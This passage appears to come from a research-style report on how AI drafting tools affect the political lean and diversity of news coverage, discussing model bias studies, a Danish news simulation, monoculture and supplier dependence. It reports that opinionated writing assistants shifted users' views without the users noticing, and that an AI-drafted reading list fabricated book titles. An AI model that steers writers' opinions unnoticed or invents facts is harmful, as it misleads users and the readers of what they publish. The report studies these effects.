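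OpenAI published its test less than three months after the order. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) points out that it was still unclear then how companies could comply. Anthropic released its own method in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) linked that release to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The pressure may well have influenced what the companies measured and announced, although both described the work as part of longer efforts.

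Little evidence suggests that the order made the models themselves more neutral. GPT-5 came out only two weeks after the order, too soon for it to explain much of the improvement OpenAI reported. OpenAI's consistency scores then fell in the outside test, and Schaul still found mostly left-leaning arguments from ChatGPT's model almost a year after the order. No study has separated the order's effect from the effects of other changes companies make between releases.

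In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall observes that the government hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias. He argues that until better tools exist, technology executives will decide their models' politics. The result could be competition between models with different, well-informed views, or control of the media by a few billionaires. If newspapers chose different models, such competition could preserve political differences between the papers.

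### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A journalist who drafts with a model that leans towards one side might come to favour that side too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from an assistant set up to argue for one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's side.

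*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examined how this happens, using 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 participants. People spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room to develop their own ideas. They didn't notice the model's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A columnist who tells an editor that the chatbot didn't change the argument may therefore be sincere but wrong.

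People may think a model's version expresses their opinion better than their own writing does. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Some may have been right, since a model can help people express a view clearly. But if a model softens an argument while improving its style, the writer may accept both changes.

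These experiments concern opinions, so they apply more directly to columns and guest essays than to news reports. The assistant in the 2023 experiment was also designed to argue one side, which a commercial model wouldn't normally do without instructions. The experiment shows that suggestions can shift a writer's position, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary chatbot would shift a journalist's.

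### From a model's lean to a newspaper's

Even if most models lean left, AI drafting would not necessarily make all newspapers lean left. The models would need to have similar leans, and those leans would have to survive each paper's instructions and editing. For the result to count as homogenization, the papers would also have to differ politically to begin with.

American tests mostly find that the models lean in the same direction, but they express that lean differently. A conservative newspaper that used Gemini in June 2026 would probably have received arguments from both sides, while one that used ChatGPT's model would have received mostly left-leaning arguments. IssueBench found the models more alike, but it included only one model from OpenAI and none from Google, Anthropic or xAI.

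Prompts can change a model's political stance, but they don't always. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 issues with several kinds of prompt. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral on 19. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect, so a bilingual publisher might get different political stances in its two editions. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's research, a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans.

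Newspapers far from the political mainstream may have more trouble. *POW* (2025) maps the range of economic and social positions that each model will express. The range of Meta's Llama models grew from version 2 to version 4, but only to about half of the map. OpenAI's range also grew, though its models still leaned heavily liberal. A radical newspaper may find that a model won't write its editorials at all, though that would also keep the model's politics out of them.

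The reporter's politics can also affect the draft. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions on their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since sources and tone hardly changed. These results are preliminary and the effect is tiny, but it would tend to keep liberal and conservative newsrooms' drafts different from each other.

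Even a lean that remains after all this doesn't necessarily make newspapers more alike. The invented scores below place three newspapers on a scale from left (negative) to right (positive).

| | Liberal paper | Centrist paper | Conservative paper | Gap between liberal and conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Every paper moves left by 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
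| Every paper moves a third of the way to a model at −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Every paper moves a third of the way to a neutral model at 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The conservative paper uses a model at 1.5 and the others one at −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If a model moves every outlet left by the same amount, the news leans further left but stays just as diverse. Outlets become more alike only when they move towards a common point, and they do so by the same amount whether that point is on the left or in the centre. Homogenization therefore depends more on how strongly a model pulls outlets together than on which way it leans. An order that made every model perfectly neutral would not solve the problem, and might make it worse if it removed the differences between models.

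In the IssueBench results, how much the model hedged depended on the position the writer asked for, which looks more like a pull toward one side than an equal shift in all drafts. A newspaper that opposed gender-inclusive language would probably get more heavily hedged drafts than one that supported it. But nobody has estimated how strong this pull is for a newspaper that supplies its own notes, instructions and editing.

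### A shared habit of balance

Companies now train models to acknowledge several sides. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, when run with its chatbot's default instructions, was more likely to mention opposing views than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI's grader penalizes one-sided coverage unless the user asked for it.

A balanced draft can improve an individual news story, but if outlets with distinct politics all adopt the same balance, their own arguments are weakened. Suppose a socialist weekly would have called the closure of a maternity ward a betrayal and a free-market paper would have called it overdue. If both instead report that supporters point to savings while critics worry about safety, neither paper makes its full argument.

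The balanced version may also present the same two sides every time. In the climate experiment by Peter and colleagues, post-training made social and political approaches less common in models' answers, so when a model adds "the other view", the view it adds may be a familiar one. The weekly's original argument, perhaps that the region should take over the hospital, could disappear from both papers even though each now looks fairer.

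Models may also favour mainstream politics over the margins in other ways. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* describes an earlier study of how well models translated speeches in the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left and far right, and they also translated the Greens' speeches poorly. A newspaper that relied on such translations would quote mainstream politicians more accurately than their challengers.

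Editors can prevent much of this by telling the model which side to argue, and IssueBench suggests that it will usually comply. They would also have to delete the hedges it adds. A partisan editor may do so willingly, but a hurried editor at a local paper may leave a balanced sentence in because it seems harmless. Balance is probably more likely than a partisan lean to survive editing, because journalists already regard it as good practice.

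### Whether published news has shifted

No published study appears to have measured whether AI drafting has changed the political lean or framing of news outlets. The tests of models use requests written by researchers or ordinary users, and the audits of AI use in newspapers don't record the politics of the articles they flag.

Any such effect would be hard to see in averages. The detector flagged fewer than one in twenty opinion pieces at the three national American papers that Russell and colleagues studied most closely. If a model had moved every flagged piece by 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Röttger and colleagues used, the average for all opinion pieces would have moved by less than 0.01. A new owner or an election could easily cause a larger change. In news, much of the heaviest AI use was in weather stories, which leave little room for political slant.

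The closest evidence comes from online discussion. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political posts and comments by liberal, neutral and conservative authors before and after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that language models polarize people's positions while moderating their hostility. This is the opposite of a shared political lean, although it would fit with people using a model to argue more politely for what they already believed. But ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, just after the American midterm elections, so other events may have contributed to the change. The result also may not apply to newsrooms, because comment writers have no editor or house style and choose their own side before writing.

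## What AI drafting does to diversity across a news market

Similar drafts reduce a market's diversity only if several outlets publish them about the same event. How often that happens depends on how much the outlets use AI and how many of them share a provider.

### How often two stories share a model

Suppose every outlet drafts a share p of its stories with AI, and three providers supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the drafts. These shares are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Now take two stories about one event, from different outlets. The chance that AI drafted both is p × p. If it did, the chance that both drafts came from the same provider is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the stories share a provider's model:

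p² × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) = 0.46p²

Here each s is a provider's share. If p is 0.09, about the level a detector found in American newspapers, the result is 0.4%. If p is 0.5, the result is 11.5%. An event covered by ten outlets has 45 pairs of stories, so 0.4% means about one matching pair for every six such events, and 11.5% means about five per event.

The formula assumes that AI use is equally likely for every story and that outlets choose their tools independently. But AI use clusters by topic. Russell and colleagues found it in 27.7% of weather stories, and at that rate the formula gives 3.5% for two weather stories, more than nine times the figure for news as a whole. Clustering also raises the market's average, because two stories about the same event share a topic. If AI drafted 18% of the stories about half of all events and none about the rest, overall use would still be 9%, but matching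 pairs would be twice as common.

A newspaper chain that picks one tool for all its papers removes the variety of providers among them. The detector flagged 67.7% of science and technology stories at Boone Newsmedia's papers. If one provider's model had helped write all the flagged stories, two science and technology stories from different Boone papers would share a model 46% of the time. People whose local papers all belong to one such chain would see far more stories that share a model than the market average suggests. At a small paper, individual habits may matter as much as the owner's choice, since Russell and colleagues found that AI use varied widely even among the ten heavy users they followed.

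But most pairs that involve AI contain only one AI-drafted story. With p at 0.09, these mixed pairs make up 16.4% of all pairs, while AI drafted both stories in only 0.8%. The effect on a market may therefore depend mainly on whether an AI-drafted story resembles the human-written ones around it.

### A simulated Danish market

Johansen and Baumann tested this by putting AI-written articles into a real collection of news. Their study, *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (latest version November 2026), uses 104,761 articles that Danish news organizations published online in 2022. Software sorted the articles day by day into 9,267 groups, most of which seem to correspond to single events. Articles by different outlets in the same group shared at least two names in 81% of cases, compared with 3% for articles from different groups on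 the same day.

The researchers then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles about each event. If they removed the town paper's story, for example, a model received another outlet's story about the same event and rewrote it in the town paper's usual style. In a second set of simulations, the model combined two other stories. The model did not receive the original article in either set. The simulations therefore represent outlets that stop reporting an event themselves and reword what others have published.

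GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout each wrote a separate version of the market's articles. Similarity was the average cosine similarity of the articles about each event, averaged across events. It was measured for the actual Danish market, in which many articles relied on the national news agency, Ritzau, and for a smaller market that excluded articles closely resembling a Ritzau dispatch. The smaller market had 51,005 articles about 5,338 events. Before any AI drafting, average similarity was 0.838 in the full market and 0.762 in the smaller one.

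The table shows how similarity changed when AI wrote half of the articles. A negative number means that coverage became more diverse.

| Material for each AI article | Market | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other article | With agency copy | −0.018 | −0.029 | −0.016 |
| One other article | Without agency copy | +0.044 | +0.030 | +0.044 |
| Two other articles | With agency copy | −0.004 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
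| Two other articles | Without agency copy | +0.010 | +0.011 | +0.021 |

Rewriting single articles made the market with agency copy more diverse and the other market less so. Combining two articles hardly changed the first market and made the second more alike. (The 2025 version of the study had reported that combining articles made the second market more diverse, so that result has not held up.)

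The changes are small. When AI wrote 10% of the articles, close to the American level of AI use, rewriting single articles lowered similarity by 0.007 to 0.012 in the market with agency copy.

### Why the starting point matters

The same kind of rewriting can have opposite effects in different markets. Suppose four outlets cover the closure of the maternity ward, and the fourth, a regional website, replaces its story with an AI rewrite of the daily's. The scores below are invented.

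| | All four had used agency copy | Each had done its own reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of every pair before | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| AI rewrite and the daily's story | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AI rewrite and each of the other two stories | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Average of all six pairs after | 0.92 | 0.72 |

In the first market, the website's old story was almost identical to everyone else's, so nearly any rewording makes coverage more varied. In the second, the old story was distinctive, and the website has replaced it with a near-copy of the daily's.

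The Danish scores follow this pattern. When GPT-4o rewrote single articles, an AI article scored about 0.91 for similarity to its source, both in the market with agency copy and in the one without it. AI articles were less similar to the other human-written articles (0.73 with agency copy and 0.70 without) than human-written articles were to each other (0.77 and 0.74). The AI articles' closeness to their sources added 0.007 to average similarity in the market with agency copy and 0.057 in the market without it.

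Part of that difference probably comes from events that few outlets covered. Removing agency copy left some events with only two or three articles, and the simulation replaced at least one article about each event. If an event has two articles and one becomes a rewrite of the other, its coverage consists of a story and a near-copy. This would explain why GPT-4o raised similarity in that market by 0.035 when it wrote 10% of the articles, almost as much as when it wrote half.

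Johansen and Baumann acknowledge that the two markets differ in more than their starting diversity. When they limited the market with agency copy to the 5,338 events that both markets covered, rewriting single articles still lowered similarity, though by less (0.010 to 0.021). Within each market, AI articles also stood out most on events where human-written coverage was most alike. Starting diversity therefore seems to matter, but the increase in similarity in the market without agency copy may be due as much to thin coverage as to varied coverage. Thin coverage is common in local news, where readers lose one of two independent accounts if a paper rewrites its only rival's report of a council meeting.

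### Combining two stories

A model that combines two articles tends to keep what they share. In the Danish simulation, AI articles retained 78–83% of the names of people, organizations and places that appeared in both sources, but only 42–47% of those that appeared in one. If a model merged the daily's hospital story with the town paper's, it would be more likely to mention the chief executive than the pregnant woman whom only the town paper interviewed.

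When the two sources differed a lot, the combined article was closer to the rest of the coverage than the sources were. The combined articles also resembled each other. In the market with agency copy, pairs of GPT-4o's combined articles had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for pairs of human-written articles.

Merging stories can still put more views into one article. Johansen and Baumann looked at 238 cases in which one source named politicians only from Denmark's left-wing bloc and the other only from the right-wing bloc. In 83% of these cases, the AI article named politicians from both blocs. An article can name a politician without including their position, but a reader of one such article would probably encounter a wider range of politicians than in either source.

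### More varied wording with less information

Lower similarity doesn't mean readers get more facts or viewpoints. Johansen and Baumann took 1,700 Ritzau articles that journalists had already adapted and asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite each one for the same outlet. The model left out 25.4% of the names in the agency's text, while the journalists left out 11.8%. The gap was smaller for numbers (14.8% vs. 11.3%).

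The journalists were not following the model's instructions, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better at an identical task. The software counted a name as kept only if it appeared in the same form. An article that changed "Danish Health Authority" to "Health Authority" would be counted as losing one name and adding another. A model told to restructure a text probably makes more such changes than a journalist who edits it lightly, so the true gap may be smaller.

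Still, the instructions that lowered similarity most also tended to make the model omit the most names and numbers, so some of the added diversity may come from missing information. If three newspapers print the same dispatch and each leaves out a different name, their stories become less alike, but every reader learns less.

By other measures, the AI articles about the same event were more uniform than the human-written ones, varying less in length, in how many names and numbers they contained, and in how positive they sounded. On average, the AI articles contained fewer names and numbers and were slightly more positive. GPT-4o and Llama wrote shorter articles than journalists did, while DeepSeek wrote longer ones.

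Sourati and colleagues found a similar loss of stylistic variety when they had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT, including Reddit stories and research abstracts. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21–50%, while the meaning stayed close to the original. A newspaper that has a model polish its own reporting may therefore keep its facts and angle but lose some of its style. The Danish simulation mostly tests what happens when an outlet keeps its style but gives up its own reporting.

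Rewording also hides copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests a common way of finding duplicate news, which scores the overlap between two articles' five-word sequences from 0 to 1 and counts 0.6 or more as a match. The method caught reprints with small edits, but it missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. It also missed two other models' rewrites of the same articles, which had a median score of 0.06.

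The French measure of originality would probably also miss most such rewrites. Embeddings still detect the link, with similarity scores of about 0.91 between AI articles and their Danish sources.

### Instructions, models and repeated rewriting

The main Danish instructions asked for a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" article in a named outlet's style, which encourages difference. Johansen and Baumann therefore tried six other sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Some left out the request for restructuring, the outlet's name or both. Others asked for a short agency-style summary, a rewrite that preserved every source and figure, or only minor edits.

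In the market with agency copy, rewriting single articles lowered similarity under all of these instructions except the request for minor edits, which made almost no difference when AI wrote half of the articles. Similarity rose slightly in that case when measured with two other embedding models. In the market without agency copy, every set of instructions raised similarity. Copying articles unchanged raised similarity in both markets. An outlet that uses AI to touch up a rival's story is therefore unlikely to make coverage more diverse.

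Using several models didn't change the pattern. When GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each wrote about a third of the AI articles, similarity still fell in the market with agency copy and rose in the market without it when they rewrote single articles. The mixed markets were more varied than one-model markets on some measures and less varied on others. For example, article lengths varied more than when GPT-4o wrote all the AI articles, but less than when DeepSeek did.

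In a further simulation, AI articles could become sources for later ones. It ran for three rounds in the market with agency copy, and DeepSeek rewrote one article at a time.

| Articles replaced in each round | Share written by AI after three rounds | Similarity after three rounds (0.838 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 0.814 |
| 25% | 57.1% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.821 |

In the last case, similarity dropped to 0.809 after the first round, then rose part of the way back. AI articles resembled each other more than they resembled human-written ones, and the share of pairs in which both articles were AI-written grew from 23% to 77%. The first outlets to reword agency copy may therefore add variety, but less of it remains as others do the same. Three rounds with one model are too few to show how far similarity would eventually rise or fall.

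The scores seem to correspond to something readers notice. In a survey, 1,201 Danes rated pairs of excerpts as more alike when the full articles had higher similarity scores. But the survey used only five pairs, and it can't show whether readers were responding to facts, framing or style.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated outlets picked their sources at random. Real newsrooms are more likely to follow a leading paper or a story that is attracting readers, which could draw coverage towards a few outlets. The simulation also kept the list of events fixed, so it can't show whether AI changes which events become news.

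The biggest omission is original reporting. Many journalists who draft with AI start from their own interviews, but no simulated outlet did. AI may also affect what reporters find before they write. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), an interview study, describes how AI-assisted research shapes the sources and perspectives editors consider. Practitioners often treated AI's limitations as problems of accuracy or craft, not of diversity. For example, an editor might reject a model's list of experts because one name was wrong, without asking why all of them worked in the capital.

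The interview study also raises a problem for any comparison between outlets. Some AI tools adapt a story for different audiences, and the versions can share a main idea but differ in essential information. If the daily publishes one version of its hospital story for parents and another for taxpayers, researchers have to decide which to compare with the town paper's story.

Publishers may also respond to AI by changing what they offer. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) found that large publishers did not produce more text but significantly increased "rich content", which usually means images, video and interactive features. Such content could make a newspaper more distinctive even as its text became more like that of other newspapers, and a measure based on text would detect only the change in the text.

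### The missing study of real outlets

No published study appears to have measured how similar rival outlets' coverage of the same events was before and after they adopted AI. Sourati and colleagues and Fitterer and colleagues studied published news but did not make this comparison. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) looks for lasting changes of style in 451 million headlines and links, but does not make the comparison either. The Korean data collected by Zhang and colleagues might make it possible, because they cover many outlets and identify articles written with a model's help.

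Research on online petitions shows how such a study could work. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the same difference-in-differences method that the Korean team used for individual journalists, comparing countries where the platform gave users an AI writing tool with countries where it did not. Access to the tool raised the average similarity of petitions posted in the same week and country by 0.056, or 23% of the earlier average of 0.240. News researchers could apply this method to a chain that introduced a drafting tool at some of its papers before others.

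Studies of whether news outlets are converging would have to be careful about article length. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The original similarity score varied with comment length. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and when they stopped shrinking, the score made the writers appear to have started converging. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the estimated jump fell from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

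Article length probably doesn't explain the direction of the Danish results. GPT-4o and Llama wrote shorter articles than journalists and DeepSeek wrote longer ones, but all three lowered similarity in the market with agency copy. In a study of real newspapers, though, a tool that made every story longer could make the papers appear to converge.

Liu also compared ChatGPT's release with more than two thousand other possible dates and found that it did not stand out. Only one change held up in the reanalysis: left-wing and right-wing users' comments had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Newspapers could show a similar trend for older reasons, such as mergers or staff cuts, so researchers would need several years of articles from before the tool arrived.

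Even a well-designed study might miss an effect if it looked only at the market's average similarity. If sharing a provider's model raised the similarity of two stories by 0.1, the average in the opening example would rise by only 0.0004 at 9% AI use. Researchers would be more likely to detect the effect if they compared pairs of newspapers in which both, one or neither used AI, and analyzed stories based on agency copy separately from original reporting.

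## The risks of relying on a few suppliers, and ways to reduce them

When many newsrooms draft with the same few models, their coverage may become similar and they may repeat the same mistakes. A single company's decision can also change or remove a tool that all of them use. Researchers call this shared reliance monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can destroy.

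### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when the shared system works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

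A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time and puts the best candidate last the other 20%. The algorithm makes the same mistake 5% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
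| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.30 | 7.08 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.83 | 7.25 |

A firm hires better people on average with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each firm's hires average 7.25, less than the 7.30 they would have averaged with recruiters. Both firms miss the best candidate only when both rankings are wrong, which happens 4% of the time with two separate recruiters (0.2 × 0.2) and 5% of the time with a shared algorithm.

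The loss is small here, and if the algorithm were more than 96% accurate, both firms would gain by sharing it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with three candidates, sharing the algorithm reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of how people rank things, sharing made no difference.

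Later research on hiring is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by simply following it. This could mean pursuing a good candidate whom rivals are less likely to approach.

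### Counting shared failures

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the harm to the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the people being judged. They use "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, such as an applicant whom every company's software rejects. Their measure is a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

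The denominator is the share of cases in which all the systems would fail if their failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than they would be by chance.

The same ratio could be calculated for errors in news. Suppose three newspapers each get 10% of their background figures wrong. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong about the same figure 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three are wrong about the same 2% of the figures, the ratio is 20, but an editor couldn't detect this overlap from each newspaper's error rate alone.

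Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people more often. Sharing training data generally had this effect, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. In image tasks, systems built on a shared model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch on a small collection of photographs.

Developers who trained only a small classifier on top of the shared model, a method called probing, also saw more shared failures than those who fine-tuned it, which adjusts the whole model. This suggests that a newspaper that fine-tunes a model might share fewer errors with its rivals than one that uses the model as supplied. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments used older, smaller models to classify images and texts rather than to write.

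### Where the comparison with news breaks down

Two firms can't hire the same person, so they make different hires even if they rank candidates identically. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether or not firms share an algorithm. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor.

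Several newspapers can choose the same angle and source, just as several awards can go to the same film. In covering a hospital, they can all open with its deficit and quote its chief executive, and none has to call the midwives' union instead. In hiring, an employer has to choose someone else if its preferred candidate takes another job. Relying on the same few models may therefore exclude more people and subjects from the news than it would from jobs.

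The hiring model also assumes that one ranking of the candidates is correct, but a hospital story has no single best angle. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore applies more directly to questions with a right answer, such as whether a birth rate or a closing date is accurate or which tip will lead to a real story, than to framing.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it discourages people from trying new things. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better results so far. In one version everybody saw all the earlier results, while in the others people were split into groups and saw only their own group's results. If the better option began with a run of bad luck, everybody in the first version could abandon it, but with separate groups, one might keep using it. The more groups there were,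 the less often the simulation failed to identify the better option.

Newspapers could make the same mistake if they all used the same audience data. If the first few stories about long drives to hospital attracted little attention, every editor might drop the subject. This risk applies more to shared audience-measurement software than to drafting models, which don't normally learn from how many people read each story.

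Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. A single system that combines the information from many separate ones can outperform them, and firms have an incentive to look for good candidates that a shared algorithm has missed. But part of their argument depends on different firms being unable to hire the same person, and news has no equivalent constraint.

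Competition could still make newspapers differ more from one another. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, modelled producers who earn less when others produce the same thing. He also had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. Stronger competition made output more varied, but less varied than would have been best for the group.

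For example, suppose that a story opening with the hospital's deficit would attract 10,000 readers, one opening with the night drive would attract 4,000, and papers that choose the same opening split its readers equally. If two papers open with the deficit, each gets 5,000 readers. Neither will switch to the night drive, because it would then get only 4,000, even though two different openings would attract 14,000 readers in total. If the night drive attracted 6,000 readers, one of the papers would switch.

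Raghavan's result holds only where producers lose something by being alike. National papers compete for many of the same readers, but two local papers in distant towns can publish nearly identical stories about vaccination without losing readers. Competitive pressure to differ is therefore likely to be weakest at small local papers, where detectors also seem to find the most AI text.

### Errors that seem to be confirmed

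In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* both published a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for a company that supplied it to both papers. The errors spread through ordinary syndication, and either paper could have caught them by looking up the titles.

A shared drafting tool could spread an error less visibly, because two reporters who separately ask the same model for a figure may print the same wrong number in different sentences. A third reporter checking the number will find two newspapers that agree, and it may then end up in an encyclopedia or a politician's speech.

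No published study appears to have traced a model's mistake across newsrooms that drafted separately, so this version of the risk is still a projection.

### When the supplier changes the model

A provider can change how its models write for all its customers at once. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version groups the guidance under five values. Models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, respect people's ability to make their own decisions, and show care.

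According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also changes some default behaviours and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Developers and users can still give their own instructions within OpenAI's limits. A newspaper with a thorough style guide may notice little difference, while a reporter who types a one-line request depends more on the defaults.

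This revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one. The Chinese news site Phoenix, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version. The revision is a real example of a decision that could affect many newsrooms at once, but nobody has measured its effect on published news. If newspapers' style did shift together after such a change, readers and researchers might mistake the shift for a change in journalism.

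### When a model disappears

A provider may also have to withdraw a model with almost no warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models remained available.

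A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners.

Any newspaper that drafted with Fable 5 would have had to switch that evening to an older Anthropic model or to another company's. No published account appears to describe how the withdrawal affected a newsroom. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A newspaper can therefore lose a drafting tool because of a dispute in which it has no part. The risk to editorial independence would be greater if a government used the same power to pressure a company whose models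 helped reporters write critical stories.

### Why newsrooms find it hard to leave

The more a newsroom builds its work around one supplier, the harder it is to switch to another. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), Felix Simon interviewed 134 news workers at 35 organizations in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with 36 outside experts. Large publishers were more likely to build their own AI tools. Most others, especially smaller ones, bought them from technology companies because they could not afford the computing power or compete for skilled staff.

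Simon argues that the complexity of AI creates lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when they are unhappy. This exposes publishers to price increases and changes in the supplier's priorities. By using the tools, publishers can also help technology companies improve products that compete for readers with the publishers' own.

The dependence Simon describes already existed in these newsrooms, but the price increases and conflicts of interest were future risks. Most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release or in the weeks just after it, and none were at local news organizations. The interviews covered many kinds of AI, including software for subscriptions and transcription.

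A drafting model may be easier to replace than some other systems that publishers rely on. A reporter who pastes notes into one chatbot can paste them into another. But a publisher that has connected a model to its archive, editing software and house instructions would have to rebuild those connections and check that the new model handles quotations, names and legal wording properly. A small newspaper may have no choice of model if its editing software comes with one built in.

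### Models trained on AI-written news

Language models learn partly from news, which now includes newspaper text written by other language models. A new model may therefore pick up an older model's habits from what looks like journalism. If this happens many times, it can cause "model collapse", in which models lose rare information and become worse at predicting human text.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several distinct models resist this decline better than one. They started with identical copies of a very small language model and divided a collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Each copy trained on its own part and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text, then divided it equally among the models for the next round of training. They did this for ten rounds.

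After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on. A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data. It had the best average only up to the third round in one family of models and the second round in the other. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average in both families. Sixteen models started much worse, because each was trained on only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time.

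With a larger version of one of the models, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in each round slowed the decline, especially for a single model, but had little effect on the best number.

Hodel and West's results support the idea that different models can correct some of each other's errors. They are weaker evidence about viewpoints, because the test measured how well the models predicted text, not how many perspectives they expressed. The models were also thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. After the first round, AI text made up at least 90% of their training material, whereas real developers can keep their older human-written text and filter out AI text with detectors.

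The first step of this process has probably already happened in news. AI companies license newspaper archives and collect articles from the web, and some of those articles now contain AI text. The rest of the process is still a projection, because no study has shown that AI-written news has made later models write less varied news.

### Reasons to worry less

News agencies concentrated the supply of news long before language models existed. In the French data from 2013, most copied text came from agencies. Outlets that already print the same dispatches have less diversity to lose, and the Danish simulation suggests that AI rewriting may even make their wording more varied.

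A news agency and an AI provider supply different things. An agency sends reporters to events, puts its name on its copy and can send a correction to every subscriber. An AI provider usually doesn't know which figures its customers have published, so nobody can correct all the stories that contain the same mistake. Editors can also recognize agency copy fairly easily, but they may mistake two drafts from the same model for separate work.

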